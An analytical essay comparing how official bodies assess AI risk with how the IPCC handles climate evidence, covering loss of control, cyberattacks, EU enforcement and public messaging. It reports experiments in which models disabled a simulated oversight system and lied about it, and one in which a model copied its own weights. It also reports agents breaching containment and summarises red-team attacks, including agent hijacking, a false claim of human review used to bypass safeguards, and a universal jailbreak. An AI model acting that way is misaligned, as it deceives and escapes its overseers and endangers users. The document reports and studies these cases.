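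On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, the UN chief asked member states to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the panel "gives all countries the same evidence to work from", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

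The panel's findings support part of this. It reported that safety testing depends largely on the goodwill of developers and that countries lack comparable evaluation standards, which is a good argument for common methods. It did not find that a single global framework would work better than several regional ones, or that a year is long enough to write one.

In the same speech to the Security Council, Guterres warned about AI in targeting and in the control of nuclear weapons, and repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons. He may well be right, but he can't rely on the panel for support because its mandate excludes these subjects. He leaves office at the end of 2026 (The Munich Eye, *Antonio Guterres urges AI risk framework within a year at Barbados summit*), so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue the framework.

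### Compared with the IPCC and the International Report

| | IPCC | International Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of mandate | Two UN bodies founded it; member governments decide on each report | Bletchley summit; Britain commissioned it | General Assembly resolution |
| Choice of authors | Governments and observers nominate; an elected bureau selects | The chair selects | The Secretary-General recommends; the General Assembly appoints |
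| Government control of the text | Governments agree the outline and approve the summary line by line | None, though nominees comment on drafts | None |
| Link to negotiations | Informs the UN climate talks | No formal link; AI summits discuss it | Annual dialogue, then the 2027 review of the Compact |

The UN panel is formally linked to talks between governments, as the IPCC is, but governments don't edit its findings, just as they don't edit the International Report. Bengio defended this arrangement at the launch, after a reporter from the news agency AFP suggested that climate scientists had spent decades describing the problem without making recommendations, and that this had not worked. Bengio answered that facts get distorted when people mix them with preferences, and cited the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary. The panel therefore leaves policy to the talks between governments.

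The arrangement allowed the panel to publish within four months of its first meeting. But governments have not agreed to the findings, so they can ignore any they dislike without consequence. Politics also affects other parts of the process, such as the choice of members, in which Ukraine saw a conflict of interest.

The UN is also closer to the report than the word "independent" may suggest. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, coordinates the secretariat, and staff from UN agencies served as rapporteurs. As safeguards, the people who helped with drafting answered to the panel on content, and the UN has no right to review or approve the findings. But Gill went too far when he described what the report documents as "independently verified" in a UN press release, because the members had summarised existing research and nobody outside the panel had yet checked the summary.

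### One chair for two reports

Bengio chairs the International Report and co-chairs the UN panel, so he can keep the two from duplicating each other. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the International Report partly to avoid such duplication. His dual role also helps governments because the two bodies' reports use the same concepts. Both, for example, describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must either act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late.

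The UN panel cites the International Report for the evidence dilemma, so this agreement doesn't show that two groups of experts reached the same conclusion separately. The panel cites that report at least seven times in all, including for the point that safety testing depends on developers' goodwill. Two other members of the panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the International Report's second edition.

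A second expert endorsement of a claim adds evidence only to the extent that it is independent of the first. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a group of experts is twice as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. One endorsement raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 67%. A second, fully independent endorsement would raise it to 80%. If the second group only repeated the first, the probability would stay at 67%.

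The UN panel's agreement falls somewhere between these two extremes. None of its other 39 members helped write the International Report's second edition, and they could have objected. The panel also covers subjects that the second edition left out, such as bias and the environment, and its findings on those subjects draw little on that edition. The agreement adds the least evidence on loss of control, because both reports rely heavily on laboratory tests of AI models for that risk and Bengio has warned about it publicly for years.

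The panel could make its agreement more informative in the 2027 report by letting members who had no part in the International Report lead the work on loss of control. It could also publish members' disagreements about loss of control, in line with its mandate to document both disagreement and consensus.

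## How evidence and uncertainty about AI risk compare with climate science

The IPCC estimates that people have caused 1.07°C of warming, and it gives a range and a probability for that range. Neither the International Report nor the UN panel gives a probability that people will lose control of an AI system. Climate science began more than a century earlier, which explains part of the difference. The rest comes from what the two fields study, and time alone won't remove it.

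### Words with fixed meanings

The IPCC's calibrated language consists of two scales. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and reflects both the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree on it. When the evidence allows a number, a report can also use a likelihood term, which stands for a fixed range of probability.

| Likelihood term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
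| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's probability bands for terms such as "very likely" overlap, so authors choose the strongest term they can defend. When the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested IPCC sentences on members of the public, people tended to read "very likely" as well below the intended minimum of 90%, even with the table of definitions in front of them. Printing the numbers beside the words helped.

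### How the IPCC arrived at 1.07°C

The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical climate estimated that people warmed the Earth's surface by 1.07°C between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019, with a likely range of 0.8°C to 1.3°C. "Likely" here means a probability of at least 66% that the true figure lies in that range. The measured warming over the same period was 1.06°C, so by the best estimate people caused practically all of it.

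The 1.07°C is the net result of a large warming and a smaller cooling. Greenhouse gases had likely warmed the planet by 1.0°C to 2.0°C. Other human influences, mainly air pollution that reflects sunlight, had likely cooled it by up to 0.8°C. The sun and volcanoes had changed the temperature by no more than about 0.1°C either way. Scientists know the total more precisely than its parts because the total has to fit the measured warming.

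It took the IPCC three decades to become this definite.

| Report | Wording on the cause of warming | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming could be largely natural | None |
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence" | None |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | At least 66% |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases very likely caused most of the recent warming | At least 90% |
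| 2013 | People are extremely likely to be the main cause since about 1950 | At least 95% |
| 2021 | It is "unequivocal" that people have warmed the planet | Stated as fact |

These are not all the same claim. The 2021 sentence, for example, leaves the amount of warming to the separate estimate of 1.07°C. But the IPCC did grow more certain, and for a good reason. In 1990 it expected that clearly detecting the human effect would take a decade or more. If the warming had stopped in the 1990s, it would have had to weaken its wording.

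### Physics, public records and many models

Physicists understood how carbon dioxide traps heat long before anyone could detect the warming. John Tyndall measured the absorption of heat by gases in his laboratory in 1859. Scientists now use a simple formula for the extra energy that carbon dioxide traps, in watts per square metre:

ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀).

C₀ is the concentration before industrialisation, about 278 parts per million, and C is the later concentration. At 2019's 410 parts per million, the formula gives about 2.1 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Theory also predicts that greenhouse gases will warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. Satellites and weather balloons have recorded a cooling stratosphere.

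The measurements behind climate science are public. Charles Keeling began recording carbon dioxide in Hawaii in 1958, and air bubbles in Antarctic ice extend the record back 800,000 years. Several groups in different countries compile global temperatures. The physicist Richard Muller doubted their work, so he started a new analysis, and in 2011 he found much the same warming.

Scientists separate human from natural causes of warming by running climate models with and without human emissions and comparing the results with measured temperatures. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten matched, and 14 did once the researchers corrected for emissions and other influences that the modellers had guessed wrongly. Some climate models share computer code, so they are not fully independent.

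### Loss of control in four reports

Researchers use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The Bengio reports and the UN panel have described this risk four times in just over two years, beginning with the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024).

| Report | On today's systems | On likelihood | Main evidence |
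|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | "no significant loss of control risk" | "Broad agreement" about known systems | The limited abilities of those systems |
| International Report, January 2025 | AI "lacks the capabilities to pose this risk" | Some experts say implausible, some likely, some a modest likelihood | Tests of OpenAI's o1; mathematical models |
| International Report, February 2026 | Systems lack the capabilities "but they are improving in relevant areas" | Some experts say implausible, others likely enough to merit attention | Laboratory tests of deception and of models noticing tests |
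| UN panel, July 2026 | Oversight mechanisms are "unable to adequately manage this" | The risk "grows significantly" as systems gain agency | Research on AI deception; laboratory tests |

In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report said that some experts considered loss of control "likely to occur" within several years. A year later, the next edition said that some considered it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention, which could mean a probability of 60% or of 1%. Readers can't tell whether expert opinion had changed or only the wording. When the IPCC moved from "likely" to "very likely", readers could see that its probability estimate had risen, because the IPCC defines each term as a range of probabilities.

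The passage on loss of control by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI omits both the reassurance about current systems and the division among experts. The panel's examples of subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions include biological weapons but not loss of control, although the evidence for loss of control is at least as indirect.

Most of that evidence comes from experiments. In one, researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. In another, a model copied what it had been told were its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. Bengio and colleagues add that models usually fail in basic ways or get caught, and did not consistently show these abilities in ordinary use.

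AI researchers have no equivalent of climate science's formula for the warming effect of carbon dioxide. In 2025 Bengio discussed mathematical models suggesting that most goals give a capable system a reason to avoid interference, since an AI whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do so once switched off. But some key mathematical models wrongly assume that a system is equally likely to learn any goal consistent with its training. Researchers also can't directly observe the goals of a general-purpose AI system.

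A better candidate for a law is that AI performance improves predictably as developers use more computing power for training. This pattern has held while models grew about a millionfold, but it is an observed regularity that could break down. It also predicts technical scores, which nobody knows how to convert into a probability of harm.

### Grading the evidence

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of them judged whether each study measured what it was supposed to measure, covered the whole property and had results that would carry over to the real world. A study that failed any of these tests counted as "speculative".

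The overall evidence for loss of control was rated "weakly plausible". This grade describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is not a probability, so it resembles the IPCC's confidence scale more than its likelihood scale. Strategic deception had the broadest support. The only two studies of self-replication pointed in opposite directions. No study did well on whether its results would apply to real use.

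Uuk and colleagues gave their lowest rating, "weakly implausible", to situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, but Bengio and colleagues had written that leading models "are starting to reliably demonstrate" instances of it. The conflict is partly about definitions. Uuk and colleagues included tests of what models know about themselves, where a model may only be repeating text from its training, while Bengio and colleagues emphasised models that recognise when they are being tested. More generous grading could also have changed the rating to "weakly plausible". Climate scientists disagree about the size of warming but all measure it in degrees, while AI researchers are still working out what to measure.

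Uuk and Koivula work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger safeguards on advanced AI, so their modest conclusion is more credible than an alarming one would have been. They argue that strong evidence on AI's most dangerous properties may never exist, because no responsible researcher would release a model to see whether it could spread. That is probably right, but if a lack of strong evidence can't count against a claim, it becomes very hard to show that the claim is false.

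### Cyberattacks leave more evidence

The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct because it includes real cases. In January 2025, Bengio reported that AI could handle hacking tasks of low and medium complexity and that state-sponsored groups were exploring its use. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had "strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored groups were actively using it.

They also judged that AI was "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes and "likely" to have contributed to influence operations, while its part in the theft of data and passwords seemed limited. They chose "very likely" for phishing because the work is clearly within AI's abilities and several sources had reported attackers using it. That explanation is useful, but they attached no probability to "very likely", so the term doesn't mean what it would in an IPCC report.

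They did not conclude that AI had increased the overall scale of attacks. Recorded attacks might also rise because defenders had become better at detecting them.

Five months later, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could cite specific flaws that AI had found. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data. A programmer can confirm such a flaw without trusting the company whose model found it. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Because these figures count repairs, they show that AI finds flaws very quickly but don't measure whether attackers have done more damage with it.

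### A privately owned object of study

Anyone with a suitable instrument can measure the carbon dioxide in the air, but a researcher usually needs the owner's permission to study a leading AI model properly. According to the UN panel, private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, and government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share".

Companies supply much of the evidence on cyberattacks too. Most of the sources that Bengio and colleagues cite for trends in attacks are AI developers or security firms, and security firms gain customers when attacks look frightening. In November 2025, one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. The developer had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed it, but outsiders cannot verify the percentage.

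AI researchers can run controlled experiments more easily than climate scientists, who have only one Earth. They can copy a model, run it a thousand times and change one condition at a time. This makes restricted access to models more frustrating, because many of the necessary experiments would be easy to do.

Publishing a warning about AI can also change the risk, whereas carbon dioxide absorbs the same amount of heat whatever the IPCC writes. If a report shows that a model can break into a certain program, the developer may restrict the model and the program's makers may fix the flaw, but attackers may also learn where to look. In spring 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organisations so that they could repair software first. If few attacks follow, a sceptic may conclude that the warning was exaggerated, even if the warning prevented them.

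Climate warnings can also change behaviour, but emissions respond over years, and scientists can calculate what would have happened without emissions cuts. AI evaluators have no established way to make the same calculation for attacks. Some therefore publish little or nothing about biological risks, so the public has the least evidence about some of the most dangerous abilities.

### How quickly the findings age

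In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could complete software tasks that take a person about half an hour with 80% reliability. For tasks of just over two hours, the success rate fell to 50%. They also wrote that most experts agreed AI could not independently complete projects lasting several days.

The length of tasks that AI agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months. If that continued, by one estimate, agents would complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030, at 80% reliability. In July the UN panel reported a faster rate, a doubling every 4.6 months since October 2024.

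If a task length L₀ doubles every d months, then after t months it is

L = L₀ × 2^(t/d).

Going from two-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks, a full working day, takes two doublings. Starting from December 2025, when the evidence for the February edition ended, agents would reach that length at 50% reliability in 14 months at the slower rate (February 2027) or about nine months at the faster one (September 2026). By December 2026, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which fits the faster rate much better.

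The IPCC's estimate has gone out of date far more slowly. Piers Forster and colleagues, who update it every year, put human-caused warming at 1.22°C for 2015–2024. That is 0.15°C above the figure for 2010–2019 and still within the IPCC's original range. By comparison, if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows about 380-fold in five years.

Other statements in the February edition were out of date within a year. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could not yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously. By December, the UK institute's tests had shown otherwise, at least in a simulated network. The February edition had also drawn its examples of evading oversight from laboratories, but in July, agents under test at the institute and at OpenAI had acted against real outside systems. Bengio and colleagues count an incident as loss of control only if regaining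 control is extremely costly or impossible. These incidents did not meet that definition, since the institute, for example, could still stop its runs.

Careful studies are the most out of date when they are published, because they take the longest. Uuk and colleagues published their grades in October 2026, but based them on AI systems from mid-2025 or earlier.

### The evidence dilemma

This delay creates the "evidence dilemma" that the International Report and the UN panel both describe. A government may entrench rules that don't work if it acts early, and may leave people unprotected if it waits.

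The reports do not always give equal space to the risks of acting too early and of waiting too long. In January 2025 Bengio warned that early measures might prove unnecessary and that waiting might make it impossible to reduce the risk. The UN panel's summary mentions only the risk of waiting, that by the time the evidence exists "it might be too late".

One objection is that the dilemma could justify action against almost any imagined danger, since its supporters can always answer that proof will come too late. To choose which dangers to act on, governments could ask for a plausible mechanism and at least some experimental support, and start with measures that are easy to reverse. Loss of control would pass that test, but it would justify only modest measures if the grades from Uuk and colleagues are right.

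Stephen Casper, one of the 2026 edition's writers, has made nearly the opposite objection. In 2025, he and two colleagues argued that waiting for evidence is a poor policy when governments could require companies to produce it, and noted that the tobacco industry had delayed regulation by demanding more proof. Their point weakens the dilemma considerably. A rule that makes developers report serious incidents is useful even if the incidents turn out to be rare, because the reports would establish that.

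### Forecasts and scenarios

The 2026 edition added forecasts to help governments plan before evidence is available. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2027, and 75% of them by 2030. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported a top score of 88% on a version that includes harder levels, which means AI passed the experts' 2030 forecast about four years early.

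Critics can reasonably ask why a government should plan around forecasts that fail so quickly. The best answer is that people could see that this forecast was wrong, whereas they could never check the statement that some experts consider a risk "sufficiently likely" to merit attention.

Forecasts are less useful where forecasters disagree and have no past cases to learn from. In a pilot study, forecasters who specialise in AI gave a median probability of 20% that six years' worth of AI progress would soon happen in two. Superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of prediction, gave 8%. A government would probably prepare quite differently for a 20% chance than for an 8% chance.

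Bengio and colleagues also included four OECD scenarios for 2030. In the first, progress stalls, and AI remains unreliable, though it quickly does work that takes people hours. In the second, AI becomes a useful assistant that still can't learn new skills well. In the third, it completes many professional tasks that take people a month. In the fourth, it matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. The OECD considered all four plausible and gave no probabilities.

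A range from stagnation to superhuman ability rules out very little, though it does discourage governments from planning for only one future. The bottom of the range is already too low, at least for software, where the leading models of December 2026 do longer tasks than those projected for 2030 in the first scenario.

The IPCC doesn't attach probabilities to its emissions scenarios either, because emissions depend on political choices. But it calculates how much warming would follow from each. Under its middle scenario, the world would be about 2.7°C warmer by the end of the century than in 1850–1900, with a very likely range of 2.1°C to 3.5°C. The OECD's scenarios describe what AI will be able to do, and there is no comparable way to calculate the harm those capabilities would cause.

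### Why risk models don't yet fill the gap

The EU's code of practice tells developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods for modelling risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the September 2026 workshop paper, found no agreement on what the state of the art is.

In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, broke nuclear reactor accidents down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined them. This method works when engineers can list the ways a system might fail. That is harder for a general-purpose AI system, because it operates in open-ended settings, its reasoning is hard to inspect and its errors can look like correct answers.

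Bengio and colleagues name three things that would all have to be present for loss of control: sufficient capabilities (C), a propensity to use them harmfully (H) and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity (D). In a risk model, the probability would be

P(loss of control) = P(C) × P(H | C) × P(D | C and H).

The vertical bar means "given", so the second term is the probability of a harmful propensity in a system that already has the capabilities. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that experts put each of the three terms between 10% and 50%. The result could then be anything from 0.1% to 12.5%, so a fivefold disagreement about each term becomes a 125-fold disagreement about the outcome.

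The workshop paper compares two proposals. One is to estimate the risk of particular scenarios, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. The other is to use Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities that researchers can update as test results and incidents come in. Bayesian networks deal better with steps that depend on each other, but they still require starting probabilities, which experts find hard to estimate reliably.

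A precise figure can also mislead. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's summary, after reviewers found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. Even so, the study's method is now standard in the industry, partly because reactors kept running long enough for engineers to collect data on how their parts fail, whereas AI models rarely stay in use that long.

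### Where the comparison holds

Loss of control is easier to compare with the IPCC's treatment of collapsing ice sheets than with the 1.07°C finding, because the IPCC's best-supported findings concern warming that has already happened. In 2021 the IPCC could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 under very high emissions. It had low confidence in that figure because scientists don't understand the ice well enough, but included it because a coastal city may need to plan for an outcome that nobody can assign a probability to. The same reasoning supports including loss of control in an official report.

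Governments have also acted on climate before the science was settled. They adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, when the IPCC still thought the observed warming might be largely natural. However, they did know from well-tested physics which gases would warm the planet.

The IPCC's confidence scale would be easier to apply to AI than its likelihood scale because it requires an agreed way to grade evidence but no probabilities. Uuk and colleagues have produced a first version of such a grading method. An AI report could express "high confidence" that criminals use AI in cyberattacks and "low confidence" that deception in the laboratory predicts deception in ordinary use. If a rating rose from "low" to "medium" between editions, readers would know that the evidence had improved, which they cannot tell from the changes of wording since 2024.

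## What official findings change in law, company practice and public belief

In the European Union, an official finding that a model is dangerous can lead to an investigation, a fine or the model's withdrawal from the market. In Britain, the same finding is not binding. In the United States, designating a model as a "covered frontier model" only brings it into a voluntary framework.

### The European route, step by step

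The EU's AI Act of 2024 created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees developers of general-purpose models. On 1 June 2026, the Commission appointed 60 experts to serve on the panel in a personal capacity for two years. The Commission publishes their declarations of interest, which the UN does not have to do for its own panel. Yoshua Bengio is also a member of the EU panel.

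The scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a particular model (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

1. The experts must have reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with "systemic risk".
2. A simple majority must approve the alert, which means 31 votes if all 60 members take part. The alert must give the relevant facts and the reasons for it.
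3. The AI Office may then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and ask for changes.
4. The Commission may also classify the model as having systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

If the developer does not comply, the Commission can order it to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company risks such a fine if it refuses to let the AI Office evaluate its model, but only bad publicity if it refuses the UK institute.

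The AI Office does not have to act on an alert. The European Commission's *Recital 163*, part of the Act's preamble, describes alerts as warnings that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but the binding articles only permit the Office to act. Ignoring a reasoned warning from a majority of its own experts would still be awkward.

Most of the largest models count as having systemic risk without any alert. The Act presumes it of every model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of the number of calculations is

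C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters in the model and D the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. Llama 3.1 405B, which three institutes tested together in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That makes about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, nearly four times the threshold. The presumption depends on the amount of training and requires no evidence about what the model can do. An alert would therefore make the most legal difference for a smaller model that turned out to have dangerous abilities.

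Without issuing an alert, one third of the experts, or 20 people, can also propose that the Commission request documents from a developer, though the AI Office may refuse.

### No sign of an alert so far

The Commission's powers to demand access to frontier models took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, pointed out how few people the evaluation unit had. Much of Europe's testing expertise is at the UK institute, which has far more technical staff but no power to demand access.

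The first big test came from the summer incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic acted against outside organisations. The Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the experts then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to both companies. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. Uuk (2026) adds in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission wanted to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

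The Commission mentions no qualified alert in its accounts of the panel's October and November meetings, so there is no public sign that the experts have used this power. They still influenced the investigation by helping to write the questions.

How far the investigation can go is uncertain. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, and a developer may test a model for months before doing so. But the Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to address risks from "development" as well as from sale and use. The Commission therefore has a decent argument if the escaped model is already on sale in Europe, but a weaker one if the company has never released it.

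In November, three campaign and research groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use the Act's full range of penalties, up to removal from the market. They also asked for the EU to be able to check what developers report about their models, such as how much computing power they used. The second request may matter more at first, because the Commission can't easily justify a fine if its only evidence is the company's own answers.

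### Britain's missing bill

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but Jonathan Reynolds rejected a testing law in December 2026, so no government bill to require testing is expected. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced a bill in March 2025 that would have created an AI Authority. Such bills seldom become law without the government's support.

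Findings may still influence decisions inside government. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, reports that it ran exercises and briefings to help officials and national security staff plan for new AI abilities. He names no decision that changed as a result, although some of those decisions would probably be secret.

### How the International Report reaches legislation

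The International Report makes no policy recommendations, so legislators can't simply turn it into law. Its influence on California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was indirect. The bill's opening findings refer to the work of a group of experts that Newsom had convened. That group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Rishi Bommasani helped to lead, cites the International Report and borrows its three categories of AI risk: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as those to the labour market. Bengio and colleagues still use these categories in the 2026 edition of the International Report.

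Citing the International Report gave the Californian experts a ready-made vocabulary and evidence base, but it created no duties. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, and those requirements would stay the same if the next International Report reached different conclusions. Nobody has shown that California would have passed a weaker law without the International Report.

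Technical guidance can affect developers' duties under this law more directly, because they must explain how they take account of national and international standards and industry best practice. If the testing methods of the US centre or the international network became accepted standards, a developer in California would have to explain how it had taken account of them.

### Government as a customer

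A government can also make test results matter by refusing to buy products that do badly on the tests. By April 2026 the US centre had signed a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the federal government. The agreement covers USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try out and compare AI tools.

According to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*, CAISI will provide ways to measure AI systems' security, reliability and performance on an agency's own tasks. It will also write guidelines for assessing systems before use and provide tools for checking them afterwards.

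This helps agencies measure products, but the published description doesn't require them to reject one that scores badly. A tax office choosing a chatbot needs different information from a security agency worried about cyberattacks, because a model that is excellent at summarising forms could still help an attacker write malicious code.

Even so, the arrangement could have more effect than many public reports, because companies want federal contracts. It doesn't depend on publication, so the reported halt to the centre's public reports need not affect it. But no agency is yet publicly known to have chosen or dropped a product because of the centre's work.

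### What developers changed after tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have described fixes they made after government testing. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the US centre had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites and other software for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

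The UK institute tested safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of problems, some of which led to engineering changes.

Anthropic published its own account that month. Government testers had found they could get past its safeguards by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the request, and Anthropic patched the flaw. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the usual detection methods missed them. Anthropic said it restructured its safeguards in response, to address the whole class of attack.

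These accounts are good evidence that institute testing can change a product, because each connects a specific fault to a specific repair. But they come from the companies, which choose what to publicise and have an interest in seeming responsive. The company and the testers also wanted the same thing in each case, since OpenAI gains nothing from an agent that strangers can hijack. Neither company said that a finding had delayed a release, so the accounts don't show what would happen if a test result threatened a profitable launch.

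The public learns much less from other mentions of testing. When Anthropic announced Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said that the UK institute had tested the model before release and shared the results with its American counterpart. The announcement did not include the results or mention any resulting change. Similar statements in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and risks, may be accurate, but they do not mean that the model passed, because the UK institute does not certify models as safe.

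The institute's own summaries can be vague too. Beaumont writes that it "helped fix critical vulnerabilities" and that its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of them, but he doesn't list the fixes. He also reports 62,000 vulnerabilities from an exercise with the security company Gray Swan, a public competition in which people tried about 1.8 million times to make AI agents break their rules. The 62,000 are successful attacks, about 3% of the attempts, and many probably exploited the same underlying flaws.

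The institute's software may be changing company practice more steadily than its findings are. The institute releases Inspect, a set of tools for running evaluations, and ControlArena for free. Beaumont reports that companies, governments and academics all use its tools. A developer that adopts them is likely to run some of its own tests in a similar way to the institute, whether or not it agrees with the institute's findings.

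### What people believe when they hear that experts agree

For more than a decade, climate researchers have studied how the public reacts to expert agreement. The broadest experiment, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), had 10,527 participants. One group read that "97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening". A second group read the same statement and also that 88% of climate scientists agree that climate change is a crisis. The control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing your teeth twice a day.

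The researchers measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how much individuals vary:

d = (average with message − average without message) / standard deviation.

The table compares people who read only the 97% message with the control group. The last column converts d to a percentile in the control group, assuming answers follow a bell curve. The 50th percentile would mean no effect.

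| What participants were asked about | d | 95% interval | Average reader's position in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of climate scientists who agree | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 | 68th percentile |
| Whether people cause climate change | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 | 54th percentile |
| Whether climate change is happening | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 | 52nd percentile |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 52nd percentile |
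| Whether society should do more | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 | 51st percentile |

The message clearly taught people what scientists think, but it changed their own beliefs only slightly and had no demonstrated direct effect on their support for action. Adding the sentence about a crisis made no further difference to beliefs, worry or support.

The message did not backfire among people on the political right or those with little trust in climate scientists. Both groups corrected their estimates of the consensus more than others did, mainly because they had started with lower estimates.

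The participants in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* were not typical of their countries. More than two-thirds had a university degree, and the national samples ranged from nine people in Lebanon to 634 in Germany. On average, participants already thought that 85% of climate scientists agreed, which left little room for that estimate to rise. They also answered within minutes of reading a single sentence, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of years of news coverage.

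Even legislators can be unaware of official findings. The IPCC's 2022 summary, which governments approved line by line, found that global emissions had to peak before 2025 to keep warming to about 1.5°C. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* reported that fewer than 15% of the British MPs surveyed knew this.

### Experiments on expert opinion about AI

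The nearest AI equivalent is a study about jobs, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, for which Menon and Zhang (2025) surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, with a different year for each group. A control group saw no date.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) found that reading a forecast made people slightly more worried about unemployment but hardly changed their support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income. The paper is inconsistent about which forecast date worried people most. It first links greater anxiety to the shorter timelines, then reports a significant increase only for the 2060 forecast, perhaps because people found it more believable.

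As in the climate results, worry changed slightly and policy preferences hardly changed. But the participants read a prediction, and nobody told them what share of experts agreed with it or that a government endorsed it.

In two experiments, *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) found that messages about scientific agreement on AI's benefits led people to perceive more agreement among scientists. This perception was associated with more favourable beliefs, more hope and more support for AI research. The messages' effects on support were indirect, and the later steps are less certain because researchers can randomly assign the messages but not the hope that follows. People may also react differently to a warning about AI.

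*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that Americans had a more negative view of AI scientists than of climate scientists, but that their views of AI scientists were less politically divided. A warning from AI experts might therefore meet more general distrust but less partisan resistance than one from climate scientists.

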